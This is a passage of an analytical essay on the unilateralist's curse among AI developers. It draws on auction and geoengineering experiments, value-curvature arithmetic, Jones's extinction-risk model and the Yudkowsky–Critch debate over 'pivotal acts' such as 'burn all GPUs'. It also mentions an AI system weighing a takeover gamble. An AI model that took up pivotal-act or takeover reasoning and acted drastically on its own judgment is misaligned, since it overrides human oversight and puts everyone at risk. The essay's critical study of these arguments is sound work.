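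The companies bid less than they expected a tract to be worth, and bid less aggressively on tracts with more than six potential bidders. Their bids on those tracts were consistent with equilibrium. The data also ruled out a model in which companies ignore what winning implies. On tracts with six or fewer potential bidders, however, Hendricks and colleagues found some overbidding, because companies overestimated what the tracts were worth.

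This is the best evidence that large organisations can reason from the decisive case. But besides having their own money at stake, the companies had advantages that AI developers lack. A sale usually offered well over a hundred tracts, and the companies could see afterwards how much oil they had found. They also employed scouts to watch which rivals were surveying an area, so they knew roughly how many competitors they faced. But they couldn't see which tracts a rival had rejected, and companies sometimes surveyed tracts they had rejected to hide which ones they wanted. With only five developers, the closest comparison would be the less competitive tracts, where the overbidding occurred.

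### A geoengineering game

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested a related problem in which actors want different things. They ran six sessions with 24 students each, who played in teams of two for 25 rounds. Each team represented a country that could pay to cool the planet, though the instructions never mentioned the climate. In the main part, teams played in groups of six. Two teams wanted a total of 2 units of cooling, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. A unit cost 4 to produce, and each team lost 10 for every unit the total was above or below its preferred level. The best total for the group was 6.

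Each team that wanted a total of 10 had a reason to keep adding units until the total reached 10, and it averaged 9.8. These teams supplied 86 percent of the cooling, and the group as a whole earned 82 percent of the most it could have. Economists call this free-driving, because whoever wants the most of something cheap can impose it on everyone else.

In half of the sessions, teams could also cancel out cooling by warming the planet. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but individual totals varied widely. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4 percent of cases, while it was zero or below in about 23 percent and 15 or more in about 16 percent. Combined earnings fell to 34 percent of the best possible, half of what theory predicted. Most of the loss came from totals that missed the target because teams could not predict what the others would do, and the rest came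 from teams spending money to cancel out each other's efforts. Even the teams that wanted 10 earned an average of only 23 per round, down from 115.

Everyone knew everyone's preferences and the exact effect of each unit, so the game does not test honest error. A team that wanted 10 had nothing to learn from the others' restraint. But the danger of giving every actor a way to reverse what the others do carries over to AI developers. If C could sabotage or counteract a launch by E, the result might be worse than the launch, even if the two efforts balanced out on average. Players could talk only to their own teammate, and Abatayo and colleagues expect that communication between teams would probably improve the results.

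### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment designed to measure the unilateralist's curse, with people or with AI agents. The jury experiments come closest, but they were designed to compare voting rules. In a fairly simple direct test, experimenters would give each participant a private signal about a shared initiative, let any of them carry it out, pay them all according to the result, and vary the group size. With signals that are 75 percent accurate, participants who follow their own signals would carry out a bad initiative 44 percent of the time in groups of two, 76 percent in groups of five and 99 percent in groups of fifteen. Participants who reason from the decisive case would do so about 43 or 44 percent of the time in groups of every size. With AI agents, the experimenters would also have to measure how often the agents make the same mistakes as one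 another, because fifteen copies of one model may behave much more like one actor than fifteen.

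## Why linear value makes a long shot look decisive

So far the five developers have disagreed only about how likely a launch is to go wrong. They might also disagree about how much better a magnificent future would be than a good one. A developer's view on this hardly matters when the possible improvements are small, but it can determine whether the developer takes a high-variance action with a tiny chance of enormous success.

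### Linear, concave and bounded value

Let x be the amount of good in a future, measured in a unit such as happy years of life, and let u(x) be that future's value. Linear value means u(x) = ax for some positive number a, so twice as much good is always twice as valuable. Concave value means each further unit adds less than the one before, as with u(x) = log(1 + x), which still grows without limit. Bounded value means u(x) never passes some ceiling. For example, the function x/(x + 0.1), which is also concave, climbs steeply at first and then levels off just below 1.

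Most people have concave preferences about money, since an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less money. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory post, suggests that these preferences may become linear at high levels of wealth, where altruism takes over from personal needs. Philosophers often derive linear value from two principles that Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, calls Impartiality (a life counts the same whenever and wherever someone lives it) and Additivity (the goodness of a future depends on the sum of the value in its lives). A future with a thousand times as many equally good lives is then a thousand times as good. A developer can hold this view out of concern for other people.

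Concave value differs from risk aversion about value itself. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the difference with Sheila, a birdwatcher whose pleasure is linear in the number of new species she sees, so the two hundredth pleases her as much as the first. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Leighton Moss offers more pleasure on average, 50 units against 49, but Pettigrew thinks it is rational for her to choose Shapwick Heath because she may not want to risk seeing nothing.

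The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory permits a developer who values the future linearly to make this cautious choice. For a gamble between nothing and a prize, it multiplies the value of the prize by R(p) instead of by the probability p. With R(p) = p^1.5, which Pettigrew considers moderate risk aversion, a 50 percent chance gets a weight of only 35 percent.

### The bar for a gamble

Suppose that a developer can secure a decent future, worth 1 unit of good, or stake it on a gamble. The gamble has a chance p of producing the best future, worth 1,000 units, and otherwise leaves nothing. If nothing has a value of zero, the expected value of the gamble is p × u(best), and the gamble beats the secure future when

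p > u(decent) / u(best).

For linear value, the right side is 1/1,000, so the bar is 0.1 percent. The bar is about 10 percent for log(1 + x) and about 91 percent for x/(x + 0.1). For a developer with linear value who uses Buchak's weighting with R(p) = p^1.5, it is 1 percent.

Claims about the size of the prize also move the bars by very different amounts. If somebody persuades the developers that the best future is worth a million units instead of 1,000, the linear bar drops to 0.0001 percent, the logarithmic bar halves to 5 percent, and the bounded one barely moves. On a linear view, a claim that success would be worth more can therefore make up for almost any lack of evidence that success is likely.

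The same arithmetic determines how much someone must be offered to give up a gamble. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an AI system with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If the system values resources linearly, people would have to offer it more than half the universe for it to cooperate. If its utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which has a ceiling of 1, it prefers a 51 percent chance of about $394 to attempting a takeover. This is why Forethought wants companies to train AI systems to have curved preferences. A developer with linear value would be similarly hard to compensate for holding back.

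### What errors do to each bar

Now suppose that the true chance of the best future is 0.05 percent. Gambling is then a mistake on every one of these views, including the linear one, which puts the gamble at 0.5 units against 1 for the secure future. But the five developers have to estimate the chance, and their estimates typically miss by a factor of ten in either direction. (The base-10 logarithm of each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1.)

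| View of value | Bar | One developer wrongly gambles | At least one of five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1% | 38% | 91% |
| Linear, with R(p) = p^1.5 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| log(1 + x) | 10% | 1.1% | 5% |
| x/(x + 0.1) | 91% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

A developer with linear value gambles if it overestimates the chance of success by a factor of two, while one with logarithmic value has to overestimate it by a factor of 200, and one with bounded value by a factor of about 1,800. The figures for bounded developers are probably too high, because most of the errors behind them would put the estimated chance above 100 percent. If the errors multiply the odds instead of the probability, the chance that at least one of five bounded developers gambles is less than 0.01 percent.

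Linear value does so badly here because it sets the threshold where probabilities are hardest to estimate. The developers have no trials to learn from, but even if they could try the gamble 1,000 times, they would see no successes 61 percent of the time if the true chance were 0.05 percent, and 37 percent of the time if it were 0.1 percent. So a thousand trials would often fail to show whether the chance was above the threshold. Testing whether the chance is above 91 percent would be much easier, since a single failure would be fairly strong evidence that it isn't.

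A concave value function doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse, however. Suppose that the true chance of success is 5 percent, which is half the logarithmic bar, and that developers typically misjudge chances of this size by a factor of two. Each logarithmic developer then gambles only if it overestimates the chance by at least one standard deviation, but at least one of five does so 58 percent of the time. A concave view is safer against long shots, but developers who hold it can still easily gamble by mistake when the true chance is just below their bar. Evidence about chances of that size is easier to get than evidence about long shots.

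### The optimizer's curse

Even without rivals, a developer with many ideas faces a further problem, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to be disappointed, for the same reason that winning bidders tend to overpay.

This compounds the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each developer considers ten different long shots, each with a true 0.05 percent chance of success, and makes independent errors about each. A single linear developer has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that seems worth taking, compared with 10 percent for a logarithmic developer and 0.6 percent for a bounded one. With five developers of the same type and fifty long shots between them, the chance that at least one developer finds one worth taking rises to practically 100 percent for linear developers, 41 percent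 for logarithmic ones and 3 percent for bounded ones.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would expect of such an option before studying it. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the revised value is

prior + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − prior),

where τ is the standard deviation of true values around the prior and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that initiatives of some kind are worth −1 on average and τ is 1. A developer that estimates one of them at +5 with a σ of 1 should revise this to +2 and still go ahead. With a σ of 3 it should revise it to −0.4 and hold back. The noisier the estimate, the less an exciting number should count.

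Shrinking estimates toward the prior mean corrects the optimizer's curse for a single decision maker whose prior is right, but it does not replace reasoning from the decisive case. When true values average zero, shrinking never changes an estimate's sign, so five developers who relied on it alone would each still act on any estimate above zero instead of requiring one above 1.13.

The developer should also shrink its estimate much more when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. The Cauchy distribution, a standard example, looks like a bell curve, but its tails fall so slowly that it has no average. If the prior is still −1 and τ is still 1, but errors follow a Cauchy distribution that puts half of them within 1 unit of the truth, an estimate of +5 implies a true value of about −0.65. An estimate of +100 implies about −0.98, because a number that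 high almost certainly reflects a mistake. No estimate would raise the expected value above about −0.25, so the developer should never act on its own estimate.

Developers that ignore this would do a lot of harm. With five developers and these Cauchy errors, an initiative worth −3 goes ahead 42 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent under normal errors. Averaging the five estimates would not help, because the average of independent Cauchy errors is as unreliable as a single error, but taking the middle estimate would work better.

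How much to shrink an estimate depends on whether the errors or the true values have the heavier tail. If very large errors are rare but a few initiatives really are worth thousands of times more than the rest, a huge estimate may be a real discovery, and a developer should hardly shrink it. Enthusiasts for a long shot usually believe they are in this position. A developer can't easily check, because it would need a record of many past estimates and their outcomes, and no such record exists for gambles with the whole future.

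Heavy tails in value also cause a problem for linear views. Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution for the total value of the future that, like the Cauchy distribution, has no expected value. Ordinary expected value theory could then not rank any option above any other, so it could not rank launching against waiting. Becoming sensitive to risk is one way to avoid this problem, but Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality and extend the theory, and thinks a strong enough extension might work. Even so, a developer that defends a launch by multiplying a small probability by an astronomical value relies on a calculation whose foundations are disputed.

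### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk would be justified under utility functions with different curvature. He assumes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Utility is linear in consumption if γ is 0, logarithmic if γ is 1, and bounded if γ is greater than 1.

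People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the extinction rate. Jones puts the current American ratio at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. With logarithmic utility this happens so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, a 57 percent rise in consumption is enough, so people should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 percent. With γ at 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, at a risk of 2 percent.

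The result is also sensitive to the level of risk. If the AI carries a 2 percent chance of extinction per year instead of 1 percent, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so people should never use it, even with logarithmic utility. Two developers who both assume logarithmic utility could therefore disagree about whether to use the AI for 40 years or not at all, because one thinks the annual risk is one percentage point higher.

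Jones then treats extinction as a one-time risk and calculates the highest risk worth accepting. His most extreme case is a singularity, in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. Halving mortality means cutting the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
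|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. The 7.1 percent figure follows from the same reasoning as the rule for gambles. When γ is 2, current American consumption already yields six sevenths of the maximum utility consumption could provide. If consumption would otherwise stay at this level, people should accept at most a one-in-seven, or 14 percent, risk of extinction to gain the rest. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would gradually provide some of the same benefit without AI, which under Jones's assumptions halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

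The last column shows that the acceptable risk depends on which goods have diminishing value. Jones bounds the utility of consumption, but his measure of welfare still adds up years of life without limit, so longer lives can justify a large gamble. If people also discount the future less, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when AI only raises consumption, but rises to 91 percent when it also halves mortality. A developer that calls itself cautious because it sees little value in unlimited wealth may therefore still value something else almost linearly, such as the number of lives or their length.

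These are illustrations, and Jones says that he made up the annual extinction risks. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 analysis of growth and existential risk, adds a reason to distrust the choice of γ. Economists use this one number both for how people trade consumption between years and for how much risk to humanity's survival they would accept, which the paper treats as an important weakness. Jones's model also makes a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks.

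### When the alternative is not secure

The bars of 0.1, 10 and 91 percent all assume that the decent future is certain. If it will arrive only with probability q, and otherwise there is nothing, the rule becomes

p > q × u(decent) / u(best).

With q at 10 percent, the bars fall to 0.01 percent for linear value, 1 percent for log(1 + x) and 9 percent for x/(x + 0.1). A true chance of 0.05 percent now justifies the gamble under linear value. It is still too low under the other two, but at least one of five developers would gamble anyway 40 percent of the time if all five used the logarithmic function, and 6 percent of the time if they used the bounded one. Desperation can therefore make a long shot look justified, much as linear value does, and arguments for a pivotal act usually assume near-certain doom.

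Nobody can observe q either. Each developer has to estimate what would happen if it held back, and the one with the most pessimistic estimate has the lowest threshold for acting. A developer can therefore be the first to act because it is unusually pessimistic about everyone else's prospects, even if it is no more optimistic than the others about its own plan.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 2026) argues for the leap partly on these grounds. It holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". According to the essay, the only basic forces driving AI forward are Moore's law, which works slowly, and investment growth, which depends on momentum and market mood. Investors take fright easily, and lost momentum will be hard to restore. A pause would therefore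 probably bring an AI winter, leaving only Moore's law, and AI would, in the essay's terms, join the revolutions that failed to happen.

None of this requires linear value. wolajacy claims that the alternative to the jump is bad and that a later jump is unlikely, and if both claims are true, a developer with bounded value should take them seriously too. The second claim is weaker. If Moore's law continues in the long run, as wolajacy accepts, computing power would eventually make another attempt possible, perhaps with less risk. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly reject the choice between now and never in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds, but they see the alternative to rushing as taking the time to do the job properly.

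The claim that everyone dies anyway is true of people alive today. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) builds a model on this claim, counting only the interests of existing people. They would live about 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and might live 1,400 more with it. Launching it then increases their life expectancy if the chance of annihilation is below 97 percent, because 40/1,400 is about 3 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

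The 97 percent figure assumes that the value of a life rises linearly with its length. If a life of x years were instead worth log(1 + x), the greatest acceptable risk would be 49 percent. That is still very high, and Bostrom likewise finds that high risks often remain acceptable to existing people when value is concave. Counting future generations too would change the answer, because annihilation would deprive them of everything, while the deaths of people now alive would not.

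### Linear reasons to wait

A linear developer that prefers a long shot to a secure but modest future may still do better to wait before taking it. Suppose the gamble now has a 0.2 percent chance of success. On a linear view it is worth 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units, more than the secure future. If ten years of safety research would raise the chance to 1 percent, with a 10 percent risk of losing everything in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9 units, so the developer should wait. To justify hurrying, it has to believe that delay would reduce its chance of success by more than research would raise it.

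Such a view can justify very long delays. Bostrom cites his 2003 work, which shows this for an impersonal standpoint that counts possible future generations, provided that the delay lowers existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* assumes that the risk of deployment falls by 10 percent a year, while humanity faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year from other causes. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as a tenth of the remaining deployment risk exceeds about 0.1 percent, so humanity should wait until that risk falls to about 1 percent. Someone who cares mainly about their own survival, and who has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, would be more reckless and deploy at about 9 percent, despite having far less at stake.

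A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives another reason to expect patience. If a breakthrough such as new physics might open up vast resources, an agent with linear value may do best to secure enough research capacity to find it, and then need no further gambles. *The AI Dilemma*, a post that summarises Jones's paper and extends his model to let pauses improve safety, also reports that some pause is optimal in certain cases, a result added after its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025.

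With several developers, though, waiting works only if all of them wait. Suppose all five have linear value and agree that waiting is right, but each has to estimate the best launch date. If their errors have a standard deviation of five years, the earliest of the five dates is on average almost six years too soon, and the developer that chose it commits everyone by launching then. Linear value makes this worse if delay seems to endanger an enormous payoff, because a small overestimate of that danger then seems like an excellent reason to launch now.

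### Same odds, different values

Suppose instead that all five developers know that the gamble has exactly a 2 percent chance of producing the best future, and that the decent future is otherwise secure. A and B hold the bounded view, C and D the logarithmic one and E the linear one. Only E gambles, since 2 percent is twenty times the linear bar. Developers in Jones's model also split if they all agree that a singularity carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and would not affect mortality. Those with γ at 2 or 3 should refuse, while one with nearly logarithmic utility should go ahead.

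The developers likely to reach such a decision may not be typical of the public. *The Economics of p(doom)* raises the possibility that it will fall to a few people with exceptionally low aversion to risk, including existential risk. More specifically, Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies could risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Both concerns apply even if everyone estimates the probabilities correctly.

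Whether this is still the unilateralist's curse depends on whether values can be mistaken. If there is a fact about how much better the best future is, each developer's view of value is an estimate of that fact, and the most linear view is the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues' model then applies unchanged. E should consider that it may have misjudged the prize, since four careful people with the same evidence valued it much less.

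If there is no such fact, nobody has made an error, and the argument from the decisive case gives E no reason to change its mind. This is closer to free-driving in the geoengineering game, where the teams that wanted the most cooling imposed it on everyone else. The result is just as one-sided, but sharing evidence will not help because E already has it. E would need a reason to give weight to what the others want, or a rule that stops it.

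In practice E may be unsure which view of value is right, but that uncertainty is a weak safeguard. Suppose E gives linear value a 10 percent chance and the bounded view 90 percent. To combine them, it has to put them on a common scale. If it sets the decent future at 1 on both views, the best future is worth 1,000 on the linear view and 1.1 on the bounded one, or about 101 on average. The bar is then about 1 percent, so E gambles at 2 percent even though it thinks linear value is probably wrong. If it instead sets the best future at 1 on both views, the decent future averages 0.82 and the bar is 82 percent. Neither view determines which scale to use, so an honest developer can reach either answer.

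Pettigrew suggests how to make such choices when other people bear the risk. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader falls while attempting it, all of them will be badly hurt. They agree about the odds and about how much the summit and their safety are worth, but three are risk-averse enough to want to go down, while five want to go on. The leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should take them down, because a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. He does not give those people a veto, since a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens think them too dangerous. On this view, E would need to know how much risk the people affected would accept, and its own attitude to risk would count for little.

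Giving extra weight to risk-averse people does not always favour restraint. The worst outcome for the climbers is a fall, and the worst in the gamble is an empty future. Pettigrew also considers a long future full of misery, which would be worse than extinction. He finds that even moderate risk aversion can then favour hastening humanity's end to avoid the small chance of such a future, and he leaves open whether this discredits the longtermist view of value he started from. A developer that feared a miserable future more than extinction could use the same reasoning to justify a drastic step.

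## The pivotal act: the argument for forcing a turning point alone

The best-known argument for drastic action by a single developer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned for over two decades that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. He argues that the first people to control a very powerful AI safely will have to use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. If he is right, a developer that holds back because of the unilateralist's curse could let someone else build an AI that causes human extinction.

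### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck until an ace, which represents a superintelligence, appears. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. Changing the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal, while raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very valuable but not pivotal. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, because the dealing would go on as before.

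A pivotal act can speed up safety research rather than attack anyone. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI makes digital copies of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would get more than 800 years of thinking time in a month, perhaps enough to work out how to make AI safe before anyone else built a dangerous system.

Yudkowsky originally used "pivotal" for disasters as well as successes, but by late 2021 writers on AI had narrowed it to events that secure a good future or make one much more likely. Arbital defines the term strictly because people are tempted to stretch it to cover whatever they already work on, such as the effect of self-driving lorries on employment. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) suggests that most people still picked up the term from context without reading the definition, and many came to use it simply for shutting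 down every other AI project. A comment on the same post recommends dropping the term because it encourages people to look for heroic actions, which are mostly not how complex systems become safer.

The strict definition counts only successes, so every pivotal act has a positive V* and a developer should obviously carry one out. But a developer can only decide whether to attempt a pivotal act, and the attempt might fail or kill everyone.

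### The case for acting

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An unsafe superhuman AI would kill everyone.
2. Somebody will build one unless somebody else prevents it.
3. Only the first developer with a safe and powerful AI can prevent it in time.
4. That developer should therefore use its AI to stop all the others.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) defends each premise. He expects that an AI much more capable than people could easily gain overwhelming power. Its builders would have to get its goals right on the first dangerous attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. AI developers couldn't all simply decide not to build it, because the necessary chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful actors all held back,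 they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

Building something weak and harmless wouldn't help either. Yudkowsky writes that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He also denies that any "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. He argues that people cannot stop all dangerous AI projects by themselves today, so they would need a system that can do things they couldn't work out how to do, and that such a system is dangerous if its goals are wrong.

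His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. He doesn't name an act he would prefer, because he thinks all the known ones are too far outside acceptable opinion.

Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting those odds follows from the rule for gambles if the alternative is almost certain death, but it looks monstrous if humanity would probably survive anyway.

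Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gives a milder version. He likes the idea of using AI to run fast digital copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. He rejects the description of a pivotal act as a desperate gamble. He compares a good future to a lock that needs a very specific key, and asks whether some pivotal act is that key.

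Bensinger's best point is that a rule that makes a careful project less likely to cause a disaster can also make it more likely that a disaster follows because the project did nothing. He compares this to American regulators blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented any harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the virus. He expects careful developers to be slower than careless ones already, so extra hurdles could leave them too late to help. Even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that a pivotal act will be necessary should want people to discuss the idea openly, since refusing to consider it means giving up if it does prove necessary.

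### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had heard the argument from dozens of people by 2022, and at least a dozen of them were serious about shutting down other projects by force. He agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe system if the world allows it. But he thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer with a safe AI does not have to stop the others alone. Well before it could stop them, the developer will probably have other surprising capabilities to show influential people who had doubted such things were possible, and those people can then help to regulate AI.

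This objection to the claim that only the first developer can act in time depends on the demonstrations coming early enough and on governments responding to them. Yudkowsky has little confidence in either. When Critch suggested that humanity should develop an emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, Yudkowsky told him to try first to get a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He thought such a ban would be vastly simpler.

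Critch also argues that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he says that other developers would fear that the planner might destroy the world by mistake, and would rush to carry out their own pivotal acts first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity of this kind leads teams to take fewer safety precautions.

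The plan would also affect the company making it. The company would have to recruit people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive might wonder whether these recruits would one day turn an AI against the company for their own idea of the greater good. Once the technology worked, the company would be under pressure to use it before rivals could defend themselves. Critch expects the intention to leak as staff change jobs.

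There is little experience to test these predictions against. Critch found in 2022 that no successful developer was planning a pivotal act alone. Bensinger fears instead that developers will avoid the subject for years and then improvise a drastic plan at the last minute. Discussing pivotal acts in public would guard against that, even if no developer intended to carry one out, so the two concerns are partly compatible.

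Finally, Critch thinks it matters who acts. He accepts that humanity should be able to shut down an AI that has escaped control, but he objects to AI developers appointing themselves to build and use that ability. Bensinger answers that a fire brigade should put out a fire before it asks everyone's opinion. But a fire brigade has public authority to enter a burning house, and the neighbours can usually see the flames, whereas a developer attempting a pivotal act would have neither advantage.

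### A pivotal process

Critch calls a change that puts humanity on a safe path a pivotal outcome. His alternative to a pivotal act is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each bring about part of that outcome. He gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the parts. Critch thinks a pivotal process is safer because the world doesn't change all at once, and more practical because nobody has to fear a single institution with a secret plan. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, and he admits that it would require solving many hard coordination problems.

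Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that the answers would involve something like a global dictatorship. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. He added that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less scary until Critch made it more specific.

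This argument works well against the immune system, whose operators would need enormous powers of surveillance and would sometimes shut down the wrong machines. It is less convincing as a defence of the pivotal act, because the lack of a detailed weaker plan doesn't make a pivotal act any more likely to work. Yudkowsky hasn't specified an act that he would carry out, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to build an AI that could do it safely.

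Several people in the debate also doubted that a developer could carry out a pivotal act. A very intelligent AI might design something quickly, but building it would still take suppliers, workers and time, and a government that noticed might seize the project. A developer would then need political support as well as technical skill, and the plan would begin to resemble Critch's process.

### How the curse applies to each premise

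The curse requires at least two actors, and the pivotal act is sometimes meant for a moment when there is only one. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that developers must act while "few or one" of them have AGI. If there is only one, its decision is as reliable as its judgment. But he forecasts that there would be six within two years. If the act were worth −1 and the developers' errors in estimating its value had a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a wrongful attempt would rise from 16 percent with one developer to 65 percent with six. Waiting therefore makes the curse worse, so the first developer has a reason to try to arrange a joint decision while there are still few others to persuade.

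The developers read the same research and train their systems in similar ways, so their errors about whether an unsafe AI would kill everyone are probably fairly correlated. Shared errors weaken the curse. The developers also share much of their information about whether others will build such an AI, although each knows more about its own plans than about its rivals'.

Developers' errors about their own systems are more independent. To conclude that it should act, a developer has to believe that its AI is safe enough for an enormous task, that it can succeed before anyone interferes, and that no government or group of companies could do the job instead. Each developer would base these beliefs on private tests and its opinion of its own trustworthiness, so its errors are likely to be flattering. The curse does the most damage here because the developer that most overrates its own AI would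 be the most likely to act.

The argument also needs all three premises to be true. Suppose that humanity survives without a pivotal act if any of them is false, and that an attempt has an even chance of success and otherwise kills everyone. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance that all three are true is more than half. A developer that was equally confident in each premise, given the ones before it, would need to be at least about 79 percent sure of each, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about one half. At 95 percent each, the attempt would lower the chance of extinction from 86 percent to 50 percent, but at 70 percent each it would raise it from 34 percent to 50 percent.

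The other developers' restraint may be poor evidence against the act. A company may refuse to attack its rivals because doing so would be illegal or bad for business, without considering whether it would save the world. Yudkowsky adds that some large developers had leaders who openly disdained talk of AI safety, so he could infer very little from their restraint.

### How much depends on the chance of doom

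If s is humanity's chance of survival with a pivotal act and q its chance without one, and survival is all that matters, the value of the act is

V* = s − q.

Yudkowsky and his critics could agree on s and still disagree about whether to act. If s is 50 percent, the act raises the chance of survival by 45 percentage points when doom is otherwise 95 percent likely, but lowers it by 40 points when doom is otherwise 10 percent likely.

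Now suppose that five developers all know s is 50 percent but have to estimate the chance of doom if nobody acts. Their estimates of the odds are typically off by a factor of four in either direction (more exactly, the errors in the log odds are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of log 4). Each developer acts if it thinks doom is more likely than not.

| True chance of doom if nobody acts | Effect of the act on the chance of survival | One developer acts | At least one of five acts |
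|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −40 points | 6% | 25% |
| 30% | −20 points | 27% | 79% |
| 70% | +20 points | 73% | 99.9% |
| 95% | +45 points | 98% | practically 100% |

When the true risk is 10 or 30 percent, the curse is a serious danger. The average harm is greater at 30 percent than at 10, because the act does less harm if it happens but is much more likely to happen. When the risk is 95 percent, the only possible mistake is not to act, and all five developers would hold back only about once in a billion cases. So anyone who believes doom is nearly certain should be glad that five developers can act independently.

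So the dispute depends largely on that one estimate, and few people share Yudkowsky's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) puts many experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who gave a 20 percent probability of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These figures answer slightly different questions, and most of them allow for whatever precautions people might take, but they are far from near-certainty.

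A developer that took its colleagues' opinions seriously might therefore change its mind. If E puts the chance of doom at 95 percent and the other four say 10, 10, 20 and 25 percent, averaging the logarithms of all five odds gives about 31 percent. That is still frightening, but too low to justify an act with an even chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky would reply that the others are wrong for reasons he can identify, and that averaging in their errors doesn't improve his estimate. He may be right, since the majority view isn't especially reliable about something that has never happened. But a developer whose unusually high estimate was mistaken would find the same reply just as convincing.

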